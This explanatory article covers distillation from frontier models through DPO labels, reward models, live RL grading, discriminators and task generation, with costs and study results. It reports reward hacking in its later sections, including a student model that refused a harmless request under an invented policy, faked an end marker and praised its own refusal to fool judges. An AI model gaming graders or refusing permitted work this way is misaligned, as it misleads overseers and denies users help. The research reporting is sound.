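$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and *r* the reward. The symbol ≻ means "preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

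A lab can use this formula to train a separate reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The loss for each pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which falls as the model scores the preferred answer further above the rejected one. The lab then trains the student by RL on the reward model's scores.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. RL of this kind normally maximizes the reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student *p* and a frozen copy of it from before training, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible student under that objective satisfies

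$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where *Z* depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z* cancels, and the student's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

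Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list. The preferred answer is correct, and the rejected one fails on lists of even length. Before training, the student gives them log probabilities of −60 and −50, so it is about 22,000 times more likely to write the faulty one. The student is still identical to its frozen copy, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After some training, both answers have a log probability of −57. The preferred answer has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 7, a difference of 10. With β at 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used, the loss is now −log σ(1), or 0.31.

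The update also gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the student ranks it relative to the frozen copy. In this example, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so training shifts towards pairs the student still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the student's text could degenerate.

### What the labels did for Zephyr

Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then trained it with DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. The resulting model, Zephyr, scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained on human preferences, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 itself scored 8.99. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics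 and programming.

The team also separated the effect of the comparisons from the effect of the good answers. More SFT, on only the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers, lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 6.19, while one pass of DPO over the pairs raised it to 7.00. On a second test that GPT-4 also graded, DPO's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. But two years later, Ettinger and colleagues also found with Olmo 3 that a student can learn from the difference between a good answer and a worse one even when copying the good answer no longer helps. SFT on the Qwen3 32B responses had made their student worse, but DPO raised its average from 70.3 to 72.9 when they paired the same responses with ones from a much smaller model.

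### A reward model needs no further access

DPO uses the labels in a single training run, which a lab can repeat with another student. A reward model trained on the labels can also score new answers, generated after the lab bought the labels.

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model called UltraRM from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using GPT-4's scores and public datasets of human preferences. They then had a student write 16 answers to each of 805 test prompts and kept the answer UltraRM scored highest for each prompt. This raised the student's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% to 91.5% without changing the student. In a separate experiment, they trained the student by RL for 80 rounds of 512 answers. UltraRM scored all of these roughly 41,000 answers without any calls to OpenAI, and the student's average win rate on three tests rose from 52.9% to 69.7%.

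GPT-4 judged those tests, which favors a student trained on GPT-4's scores. Human raters who checked a sample gave the student an average win rate of 64.3%, compared with the 67.3% GPT-4 gave it on the same sample. On one of the three tests, however, the human raters gave it 46.3% and GPT-4 gave it 61.0%. The student's average score on question-answering benchmarks rose by only one point, so it had mostly learned to give answers that people and AI judges prefer.

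The provider cannot stop any of this by closing the lab's account after the labels arrive, because the lab can run the reward model on its own computers for as long as it likes. Live grading, by contrast, needs a new call to the provider's model for every attempt. But a reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to the answers it trained on, and RL changes how the student writes. The penalty for moving away from the frozen copy is partly there to keep the student where the reward model is still accurate. A student that improves a lot may therefore need a new reward model and new labels.

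Not every lab has to buy even the first batch. The Zephyr team downloaded UltraFeedback, and so could anyone else.

### GPT-4o as judge in Tülu 3, and later practice

The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a larger version of the same process. GPT-4o scored the answers on the same four qualities, and the team built 354,192 pairs and used 271,409 of them for the 8-billion-parameter model. At Lambert's estimated prices, labeling all the pairs would cost under $3,600 with a model and at least $350,000 with people.

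The team included the student's own answers, which made the labels more useful than using only other models' answers. It also used more prompts instead of more pairs per prompt. Adding new prompts improved average results, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining the same answers did not.

*Tulu 3* also has the most direct measurement of a frontier judge's leverage. The team had five judges label the same 10,000 prompts and their answers, then trained a student on each set of labels:

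| Judge | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open-weight) | 56.6 |

GPT-4o's advantage over the best open-weight judge was a tenth of a point. The team chose it because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast for large batches. The prompts were general, so the result doesn't rule out a larger advantage on answers that only a frontier model can judge, such as difficult proofs.

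Labs still buy such labels, but they combine them with other preference data. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace, Ettinger and colleagues combined preference pairs judged by GPT-4.1 with pairs that needed no strong judge. Preference training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 12.7 to 35.2, before any RL. They don't report how much of that gain came from GPT-4.1's labels.

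The leading labs publish little about their preference data. According to Lambert, they still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that model-written labels work about as well. He also cites research in which the best results came from sending the hardest comparisons to people and most of the others to a model.

### Turning the judge into programs

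A lab can also use a frontier model to write scoring programs instead of buying individual preference labels. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write 80 short Python programs, each of which scores an answer on one of ten criteria, such as relevance, clarity or specific evidence. The programs use simple measures such as sentence length or word overlap with the question.

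Each program scores two answers and votes for the one with the higher score, or abstains if the scores are close. The researchers tested the programs on up to 500 labeled pairs and discarded those that did worse than chance. They kept the most accurate of the rest, 8 programs for one dataset and 21 for another, and combined their votes using weights estimated from how often the programs agreed.

The researchers then relabeled 20,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM, whose original labels came from GPT-4. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as a reward model on each set of labels. RewardBench is a separate test in which the reward model has to pick the better of two answers.

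| Dataset and labels | Estimated API cost | Accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

The programs cost about 50 times less for Prometheus and 45 times less for JudgeLM, and the savings grow with the dataset because reusing the programs costs nothing more. The quality result is weaker than it looks because none of the four reward models does well on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%. On the benchmark's harder chat questions, the Prometheus model trained on the programs' labels got only 30.0% right. GPT-4 also wrote the reference labels for both datasets' own tests, which gives the models trained on GPT-4's labels an advantage on those tests.

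The researchers' other tests suggest that a strong model is useful for writing the programs. Programs written by GPT-4o were 6.6 percentage points less accurate on Prometheus than those by Claude Opus 4.6, and 8.3 points less accurate on JudgeLM. A lab needs very few outputs for this, and a provider would find 80 requests for a Python function much harder to notice than 20,000 grading requests. For judging pairs directly, an open-weight model did as well as a proprietary one. Across five datasets, Qwen2.5 14B matched the reference labels 87.8% of the time and GPT-4.1 87.7%, compared with 78.1% for the programs.

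### How a judge's biases reach the student

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels are noisy but have little bias, while a model's labels are consistent but biased. More labels average out noise, but a model trained on more biased labels learns the bias more firmly.

Length is the clearest case. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, the judge picks the longer one 70% of the time. A reward model that fits those labels will give the longer answer about 0.85 more reward, since σ(0.85) is 0.7. RL then rewards the student for padding every answer, including ones the judge never labeled. DPO learns the same preference directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. Ettinger and colleagues limited this by controlling for length when they built their pairs. *Tulu 3* instead divided each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens in the loss, which worked best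 of the versions tested.

Many judges also favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. Huang, Qiu and Sala showed nine open-weight models pairs of equally good answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed between 40% and 94% of the verdicts. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to frontier judges. If the lab randomizes the order, this bias mostly adds noise. A judge that decides on merit 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first answer will still prefer the better one in 80% of pairs. But if the lab always puts the student's answer first, the labels will overrate the student.

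Models also tend to prefer text they wrote themselves, so a lab that buys only preference labels can still end up with a model that writes like the judge. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them. Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model families so that a given style would appear in both good and bad answers. This makes style a less reliable clue to quality, but it doesn't stop GPT-4 from favoring its own answers. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favors both models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong, so a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge can hide these flaws.

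Programs have biases too, but a lab can find them by reading the code. Each program scores one answer at a time, so the order of the answers has no effect. But adding headings, bullet points and emojis to an answer changed 23.1% of the programs' verdicts, a larger share than for any of the nine models. Some programs gave extra points for lists. After Claude Code edited the programs to remove such bonuses, the share of changed verdicts fell to 13.7%, although the answer with added formatting won slightly more often than before.

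A lab that uses an open-weight judge can also inspect the model's activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) identifies patterns in these activations, called directions, that carry the judge's position and length bias and can be switched off. An API customer has no access to the activations and has to correct for the bias using only the judge's inputs and outputs.

A judge can even pass on a preference that has nothing to do with the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student model wrote only number sequences. The judge was another copy of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, instructed to love a particular animal. For each prompt, the researchers labeled the sequence whose probability rose most under those instructions as preferred and the one whose probability rose least as rejected. After DPO on these pairs, the student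 chose the judge's favorite animal more readily than a control model did, and swapping the labels had the opposite effect. The effect was weak for one of the three animals. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the same kind of transfer through scores during RL, mainly with judges made from the student's own base model.

Rivals buying labels from a closed model have less reason to worry about this effect. Their student model usually has a different architecture from the judge, and the main experiment by Magistrali and colleagues required the judge's token probabilities, which newer frontier APIs often don't provide.

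## Frontier models as graders during reinforcement learning

A reward model trained on stored labels becomes less reliable as the student's writing changes. A lab can avoid this by paying to have the frontier model grade the student's newest attempts during RL. This keeps the judgments up to date, but the frontier model has to grade every attempt, about a million in a medium-sized run.

### One step with an outside judge

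Suppose the prompt is "Can someone on the blood thinner warfarin take ibuprofen for a headache?" No program can check a free-text answer, so the lab writes a rubric with three weighted criteria. An answer should warn about bleeding (weight 5) and suggest acetaminophen instead (3), and it should not give an unsafe dose (−2). The student writes four answers, and the lab sends each one to the frontier model with the question and the rubric. The frontier model returns a yes or no for each criterion.

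Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn those replies into a score between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An answer earns the points for a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes.

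The lab then compares each score with the others in its group. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind most of the experiments below, the advantage of answer *i* is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

The four scores here have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.29. None of the answers gives an unsafe dose.

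| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding and suggests acetaminophen | 1.0 | +1.37 |
| Only warns about bleeding | 0.7 | +0.34 |
| Only suggests acetaminophen | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| Only says to ask a pharmacist | 0.2 | −1.37 |

The update makes every token of the first two answers more likely and every token of the last two less likely, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability. The student then answers the next prompts, and the lab sends those answers out for grading.

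Only differences within a group affect the advantages, so a judge that is equally harsh on every answer does no damage, but an inconsistent judge is more harmful. If the judge wrongly credited the fourth answer with the warning, that answer's score would rise to 0.7 and its advantage to −0.14. The second answer's advantage would turn negative and the third's would fall from −0.34 to −1.26, even though the judge had graded both correctly. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences. If three answers score 0.50 and the fourth scores 0.51, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73.

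### What a million gradings cost

A run of 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight attempts at each prompt, needs 1,024,000 gradings. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs each needed about a million, from five passes through 12,519 prompts with 16 attempts per prompt on each pass.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol (*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). The estimates below assume 1,000 output tokens per grading, including hidden reasoning, and leave out the question and the rubric, which are usually short.

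| Judge | 5,000-token answers | 100,000-token agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $82,000 | $860,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $41,000 | $430,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $20,000 | $215,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1,000 | $54,000 |

When grading short answers, half of the bill is for tokens the judge generates, so longer reasoning costs noticeably more. When grading agent runs, nearly all of the bill is for tokens the judge reads. Haiku's price rises fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and adding the rubric would push these runs just over that limit. Trimming each run slightly would cut the bill from $54,000 to about $11,000.

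Caching makes it cheaper to send a model the same text again. It doesn't help much the first time an attempt is graded, because every attempt is new, but it greatly reduces the cost of grading the same attempt again. With Fable 5.2, reading a 100,000-token run costs 80 cents, or a dollar if the lab stores it in the cache, and reading it again within five minutes costs 2 cents. A lab could therefore average several verdicts on each agent run, with each verdict after the first costing a few cents.

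The grading bill depends on the number and length of the attempts, not on the size of the student, so a frontier judge is very expensive relative to the cost of training a small student. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter student on 16 GPUs for about a day and a half, which would cost about $1,700 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Having Fable 5.2 grade the same million answers could cost more than $50,000. At the same GPU rate, the nine days of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost about $660,000. A frontier judge would add about an eighth to that for short answers and more than double it for long agent runs.

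### Delay, limits and refusals

The training program cannot compute an advantage until it has the scores for the whole group. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained students for up to 1,200 steps in about 120 hours, or about six minutes per step. They ran the judges on their own hardware and gave them as many GPUs as the student.

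Anthropic's Batch API halves the price but takes longer to return results. If every batch took an hour, 1,000 training steps would take about six weeks. The student could write new attempts while the lab waited, but the lab would then be training it on attempts from a slightly outdated version.

Ordinary requests are faster, but the lab has to send them in bursts. To get 1,024 short answers graded within a minute, it has to send about 5 million tokens, or about 100 million for agent runs. Anthropic limits requests according to a customer's usage tier, so a lab might have to spread the work over many accounts.

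Losing access to the frontier model partway through is worse for a lab that uses it for live grading than for one that buys outputs it can store. A half-finished set of solutions is still useful for SFT, whereas an RL run that loses its judge has to stop or switch to another one. GRPO makes switching easier because it cancels out any overall difference in strictness between the two judges. But the new judge may reward different things, and the student then has to unlearn some of what the old one rewarded.

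A provider can also leave the account open but return worse answers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 did not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, and degraded its responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. A lab would notice refusals, although they could leave gaps in the scores for a medical or chemistry training run. Degraded grades are harder to spot because they are still valid numbers, so the student model trains on them.

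### How much a stronger judge helps

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much the choice of judge matters. They trained student models on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o mini or OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results.

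Before training, the researchers compared candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict and, on a separate set of answers, with human experts' verdicts. The score for matching experts is out of 100 and gives equal weight to passes and failures.

| Judge | Agreement with panel, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Match with experts, medicine | Match with experts, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
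| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 96.2% | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 95.8% | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The three panel members agree with one another more than GPT-OSS-120B agrees with them, but all four match the experts about equally well. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, was within about a point of the best panel member and ahead of GPT-5.4. On this evidence, frontier models have little advantage as judges over a free model.

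However, the experts had graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models' mistakes may be harder to catch. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports much larger differences on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. On those items, the accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

As training went on, a weak judge increasingly gave the student credit that the panel rejected. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

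HealthBench, an outside test of medical conversations, showed the same split. The student trained with GPT-4o mini as its judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's scores kept rising. A lab that watched only those scores would have kept the worse version of this student. The other student improved until about step 350 and then held steady.

This is reward hacking, in which the student raises its score by exploiting the grader's mistakes. The most common mistake, in a third of the cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In about a fifth, the grader accepted an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o mini made them about seven times as often as the other judge.

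No student in this study trained with a frontier model as its judge, and each configuration ran only once. The study therefore shows that a poor judge can spoil a training run, but not whether a frontier judge would have produced a better student than GPT-OSS-120B did.

A better judge also can't make up for a poor rubric. The panel compared the medical student trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the model it started from. It preferred the trained student on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the student gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness, and its answers were 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the student learned to include more. Once the judge is reasonably good, who writes the rubric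 may matter more than which model applies it.

### Students that learn to fool the judge

Liu and colleagues, from Meta and Yale, compared judge models that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as correct and had it rate about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen judges on those scores, used the judges to train student models, and then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the students.

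All the models trained with non-reasoning judges ended up with nearly perfect scores from their training judge but falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Using a larger judge only delayed this. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very well with both their training judge and GPT-OSS-120B. The judges' accuracy on a fixed test would not have predicted this difference, since the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B more closely (87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (85.9).

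But one student earned its high scores with a trick. The scores of students with reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. The researchers read 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and found the same strategy in all of them. The student refused the request on the grounds that it broke a policy, wrote a marker to suggest that the response had ended, and added a note praising the refusal. It then made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for, which in one case was 350 words on habits for success.

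The trick worked on judges the student had never trained against. GPT-4.1 preferred the student's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark. That put the small Llama model above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. Rewriting GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to warn against the trick did not stop it.

A frontier judge from late 2026 might detect this trick, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Still, a weak student found a flaw in much stronger judges after about a thousand steps, the length of the run priced above. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Students began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes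 a testbed for such experiments and an automated method for finding reward hacking in training records.

The reasoning judges also depended on raw reasoning traces, which frontier providers withhold. When Liu and colleagues trained the judges on GPT-OSS-120B's scores alone, without its reasoning traces, the students went back to ordinary reward hacking. A lab that bought scores from Claude could ask for an explanation with each one, as the Frontier Model Forum says some callers do, but it would not get the raw trace.

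Token probabilities are useful for grading too. Liu and colleagues used the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as the reward. If the judge gave a 7 a probability of 60% and an 8 a probability of 40%, the reward would be 7.4. This separates answers that would otherwise tie. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a judge answer only yes or no about a student model's reasoning and computed the reward from the probabilities of the two words. With a strong open-weight judge, this worked about as well on mathematics as checking against known answers. The newest closed models often don't return these probabilities, so customers would have to ask repeatedly and average the replies.

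### A discriminator as the grader

A lab can score responses during training without calling the teacher's API if it trains a discriminator, its own model that learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, using 200,000 responses from GPT-5-Chat. Their discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs one number. It trains with the same Bradley–Terry loss as an ordinary reward model, except that the teacher's response is always the preferred one. Its score is the student's reward in GRPO, so the student gets a higher reward when its answers look more like the teacher's. As the student's answers improve, the discriminator has to learn to detect subtler differences.

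Ye and colleagues found that the discriminator has to keep learning. When they trained one in advance and froze it, the student was hacking it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept training, they saw no hacking over thousands of steps.

The student and discriminator also have to start out evenly matched, so the researchers first gave the student a round of SFT on the teacher's responses and trained the discriminator on the same data. With this preparation, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 on their main test, compared with 49.2 for SFT alone, 49.7 without the student's preparation, and 49.0 without the discriminator's. A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), tries to make the reward steadier by also comparing the teacher's answers with the student's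 older ones.

The discriminator requires relatively few frontier outputs. After the preparation, the student went through the 200,000 prompts twice, so the discriminator scored at least 400,000 answers without a call to OpenAI. At Fable 5.2's prices, the output tokens for the 200,000 teacher responses would cost at most about $12,000, given the researchers' limit of 1,536 tokens per response. The provider would see only ordinary questions, not student answers or rubrics. The Frontier Model Forum lists this method among the techniques it worries about.

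Because the score measures resemblance to the teacher, a correct answer in an unfamiliar style can lose to a wrong one that sounds like GPT-5-Chat, and the reward does not encourage the student to do better than its teacher. Ye and colleagues tested mostly general chat, where style matters a lot, and did not compare GPT-5-Chat with an open-weight teacher. It is unknown how well the method works for long agent tasks or how much of the gain requires a frontier model.

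### The dispute over distillation during RL

In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026), the analyst Ben Thompson argues that distillation has become a bigger advantage for Chinese labs as RL has become more important. He writes that these labs can use the frontier labs' models as teachers instead of building RL environments from scratch. Lambert disputed this claim in his August post, writing that labs can't afford to use Fable that way and that graders in RL are messy. He also thought the grading traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek was too small to have had much effect.

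Thompson gives no experiment or figures for his claim. A judge can replace an environment's scoring rule, but the lab still needs tasks, and agents also need tools and somewhere to run. If he means that labs copy a frontier agent's solutions instead of doing RL, there is good evidence for large gains, but copying solutions is SFT. The joint US advisory mentions RL but is too vague to settle the question. His broader point, that distillation saves labs money on post-training, could be right even if none of them uses a frontier model as a live grader.

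Whether Lambert is right about cost depends on what the lab wants graded. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a quarter more than Fable 5.2 costs now. At the launch price, grading the million short answers would cost about $102,000, and grading the agent runs would cost about $1.1 million. A company that can train Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, can afford the first and probably the second. A run ten times as long, or several failed runs before a good one, would raise the agent bill to over $10 million. So "can't afford" is an exaggeration for short answers but reasonable for large-scale agent training. The stronger economic objection is that GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts about as well as the frontier judges did, and a lab can run it on its own machines.

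The experiments also support his remark about messy graders, but grading can still help. Mahmoud and colleagues' student model improved on HealthBench with GPT-OSS-120B as its judge and kept the gain.

Lambert guesses that DeepSeek used the grades for a small experiment or to initialize an internal model. Lambert cites no count, but the available figures support the guess. Anthropic put DeepSeek's whole campaign at over 150,000 exchanges, only some of which were for grading. Even if every exchange had graded one answer, they would cover only about 146 steps of the run priced above. By comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues' better student was still improving after some 700,000 gradings.

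One exchange can include several gradings, however. UltraFeedback put four answers in each request. If DeepSeek had sent all eight attempts at a question together, 128,000 exchanges would have been enough for all 1,000 steps. It could also have had a cheaper judge grade everything and sent Claude only the doubtful cases, in which case 150,000 gradings would cover about one attempt in seven. Anthropic's account doesn't indicate whether DeepSeek did either.

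DeepSeek could have gotten much more from the grades by training its own judge on them. Liu and colleagues trained a judge on about 164,000 scored answers, and UltraRM's training data included GPT-4's scores for answers to about 64,000 prompts. With its own judge, DeepSeek could have graded as many attempts as it liked on its own hardware, though the student might have learned to fool the judge. Lambert may mean this by "initialize an internal model", and if so, a small number of samples is weak evidence of a small effect. To show a large effect, researchers would have to train one judge on Claude's grades and another on an open-weight model's, then train a student with each and compare the results. Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek has published such a comparison.

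## Frontier models as writers of tasks, tests and rubrics

Live grading takes a new API call for every attempt, but a lab can avoid most of those calls by having a frontier model write a task and its scoring rule once, then running both on its own machines. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, paid an average of 23 cents per programming problem for GPT-4o to write tests, and checking one attempt against them takes about five seconds on a processor. Writing the tests still costs 23 cents if a student model attempts the problem 80 times during training, while having Claude Fable 5.2 grade 80 short answers would cost about $6.40.

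A task also lets the student learn from its own attempts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same expert answers for imitation and for RL, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and medical prompts from HealthBench. The model scored 20.4% on held-out prompts after SFT on the expert answers, and 35.9% after RL against grading rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from those answers. The RL run used far more computing, and HealthBench grades with rubrics, so the value of a task doesn't explain the whole gap.

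Anthropic's figure of "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for a distiller's RL is realistic. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 RL tasks for agents, though DeepSeek describes using its own models to build them.

### Bugs planted in working code

Breaking a working program is a quick way to make a programming task. Yang, Lieret and colleagues made SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks this way. An agent installed each of 128 Python projects and ran its existing tests, and a person spent about seven minutes checking each installation. The team then generated candidate bugs by several methods and kept those that made at least one passing test fail. Finally, a language model read the code change, a failing test and the test output, and wrote a bug report like those on GitHub.

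To compare the methods, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve tasks of each kind and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on 507 successful runs per method:

| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Student's score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a bug to a function on request | 56.0% | 0.38 cents | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93 cents | 8.8% |
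| A model undoes an old change to the project | 33.8% | 5.53 cents | 9.2% |
| A program makes random edits | 40.2% | Nothing | 8.6% |

The margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the last three methods, one of which uses no model, are indistinguishable. Asking a model directly for a bug was cheap but produced the worst training material. The student scored about the same with model-written bug reports (7.7%) as with the original ones (7.8%). With fixed templates, it scored 6.4%, and Claude's runs contained 31% fewer distinct actions. The whole dataset cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

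Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, compared different models as bug writers. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and the small open-weight Qwen3.5-9B the same files and had each rewrite functions as in SWE-smith. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 13,407 real bug fixes run backwards, with the fixed code as the input and the change that restores the bug as the target. A second fine-tuned version describes the bug in words, and another model then makes the edit. Two coding agents tried to solve the resulting tasks:

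| Bug writer | Solved by GLM-5.3-Flash | Solved by Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 48.4% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 45.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned to write the bug | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned to describe the bug | 35.3% | 37.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini's tasks were barely harder than those of the open-weight DeepSeek model, and fine-tuning a small model made more difference than choosing a better one. After 200 tries per file, 88% of the fine-tuned model's usable bugs were distinct, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash when it was asked outright for bugs. In 61.2% of comparisons, three software engineers judged the last writer's bugs more likely to occur in practice than real ones. Real bugs do occur by definition, so this measures how plausible the bugs looked more than how realistic they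 were.

This is the closest 2026 comparison of proprietary and open-weight task writers, but it leaves the main question open. GPT-5.4-mini is not a top frontier model, and Chen and colleagues did not train a student model on any of the tasks. A low solve rate can also come from a vague bug report, and SWE-smith's harder tasks were not reliably better for training.

### Tool-use problems built from nothing

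For an agent that plans trips or manages orders, there may be no working program to break, so the model writing the task has to create the whole environment. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an agent that starts with a category such as travel planning, collects data from the internet and stores it in a database. The agent then writes tools for reading the data, such as a function that lists a city's hotels.

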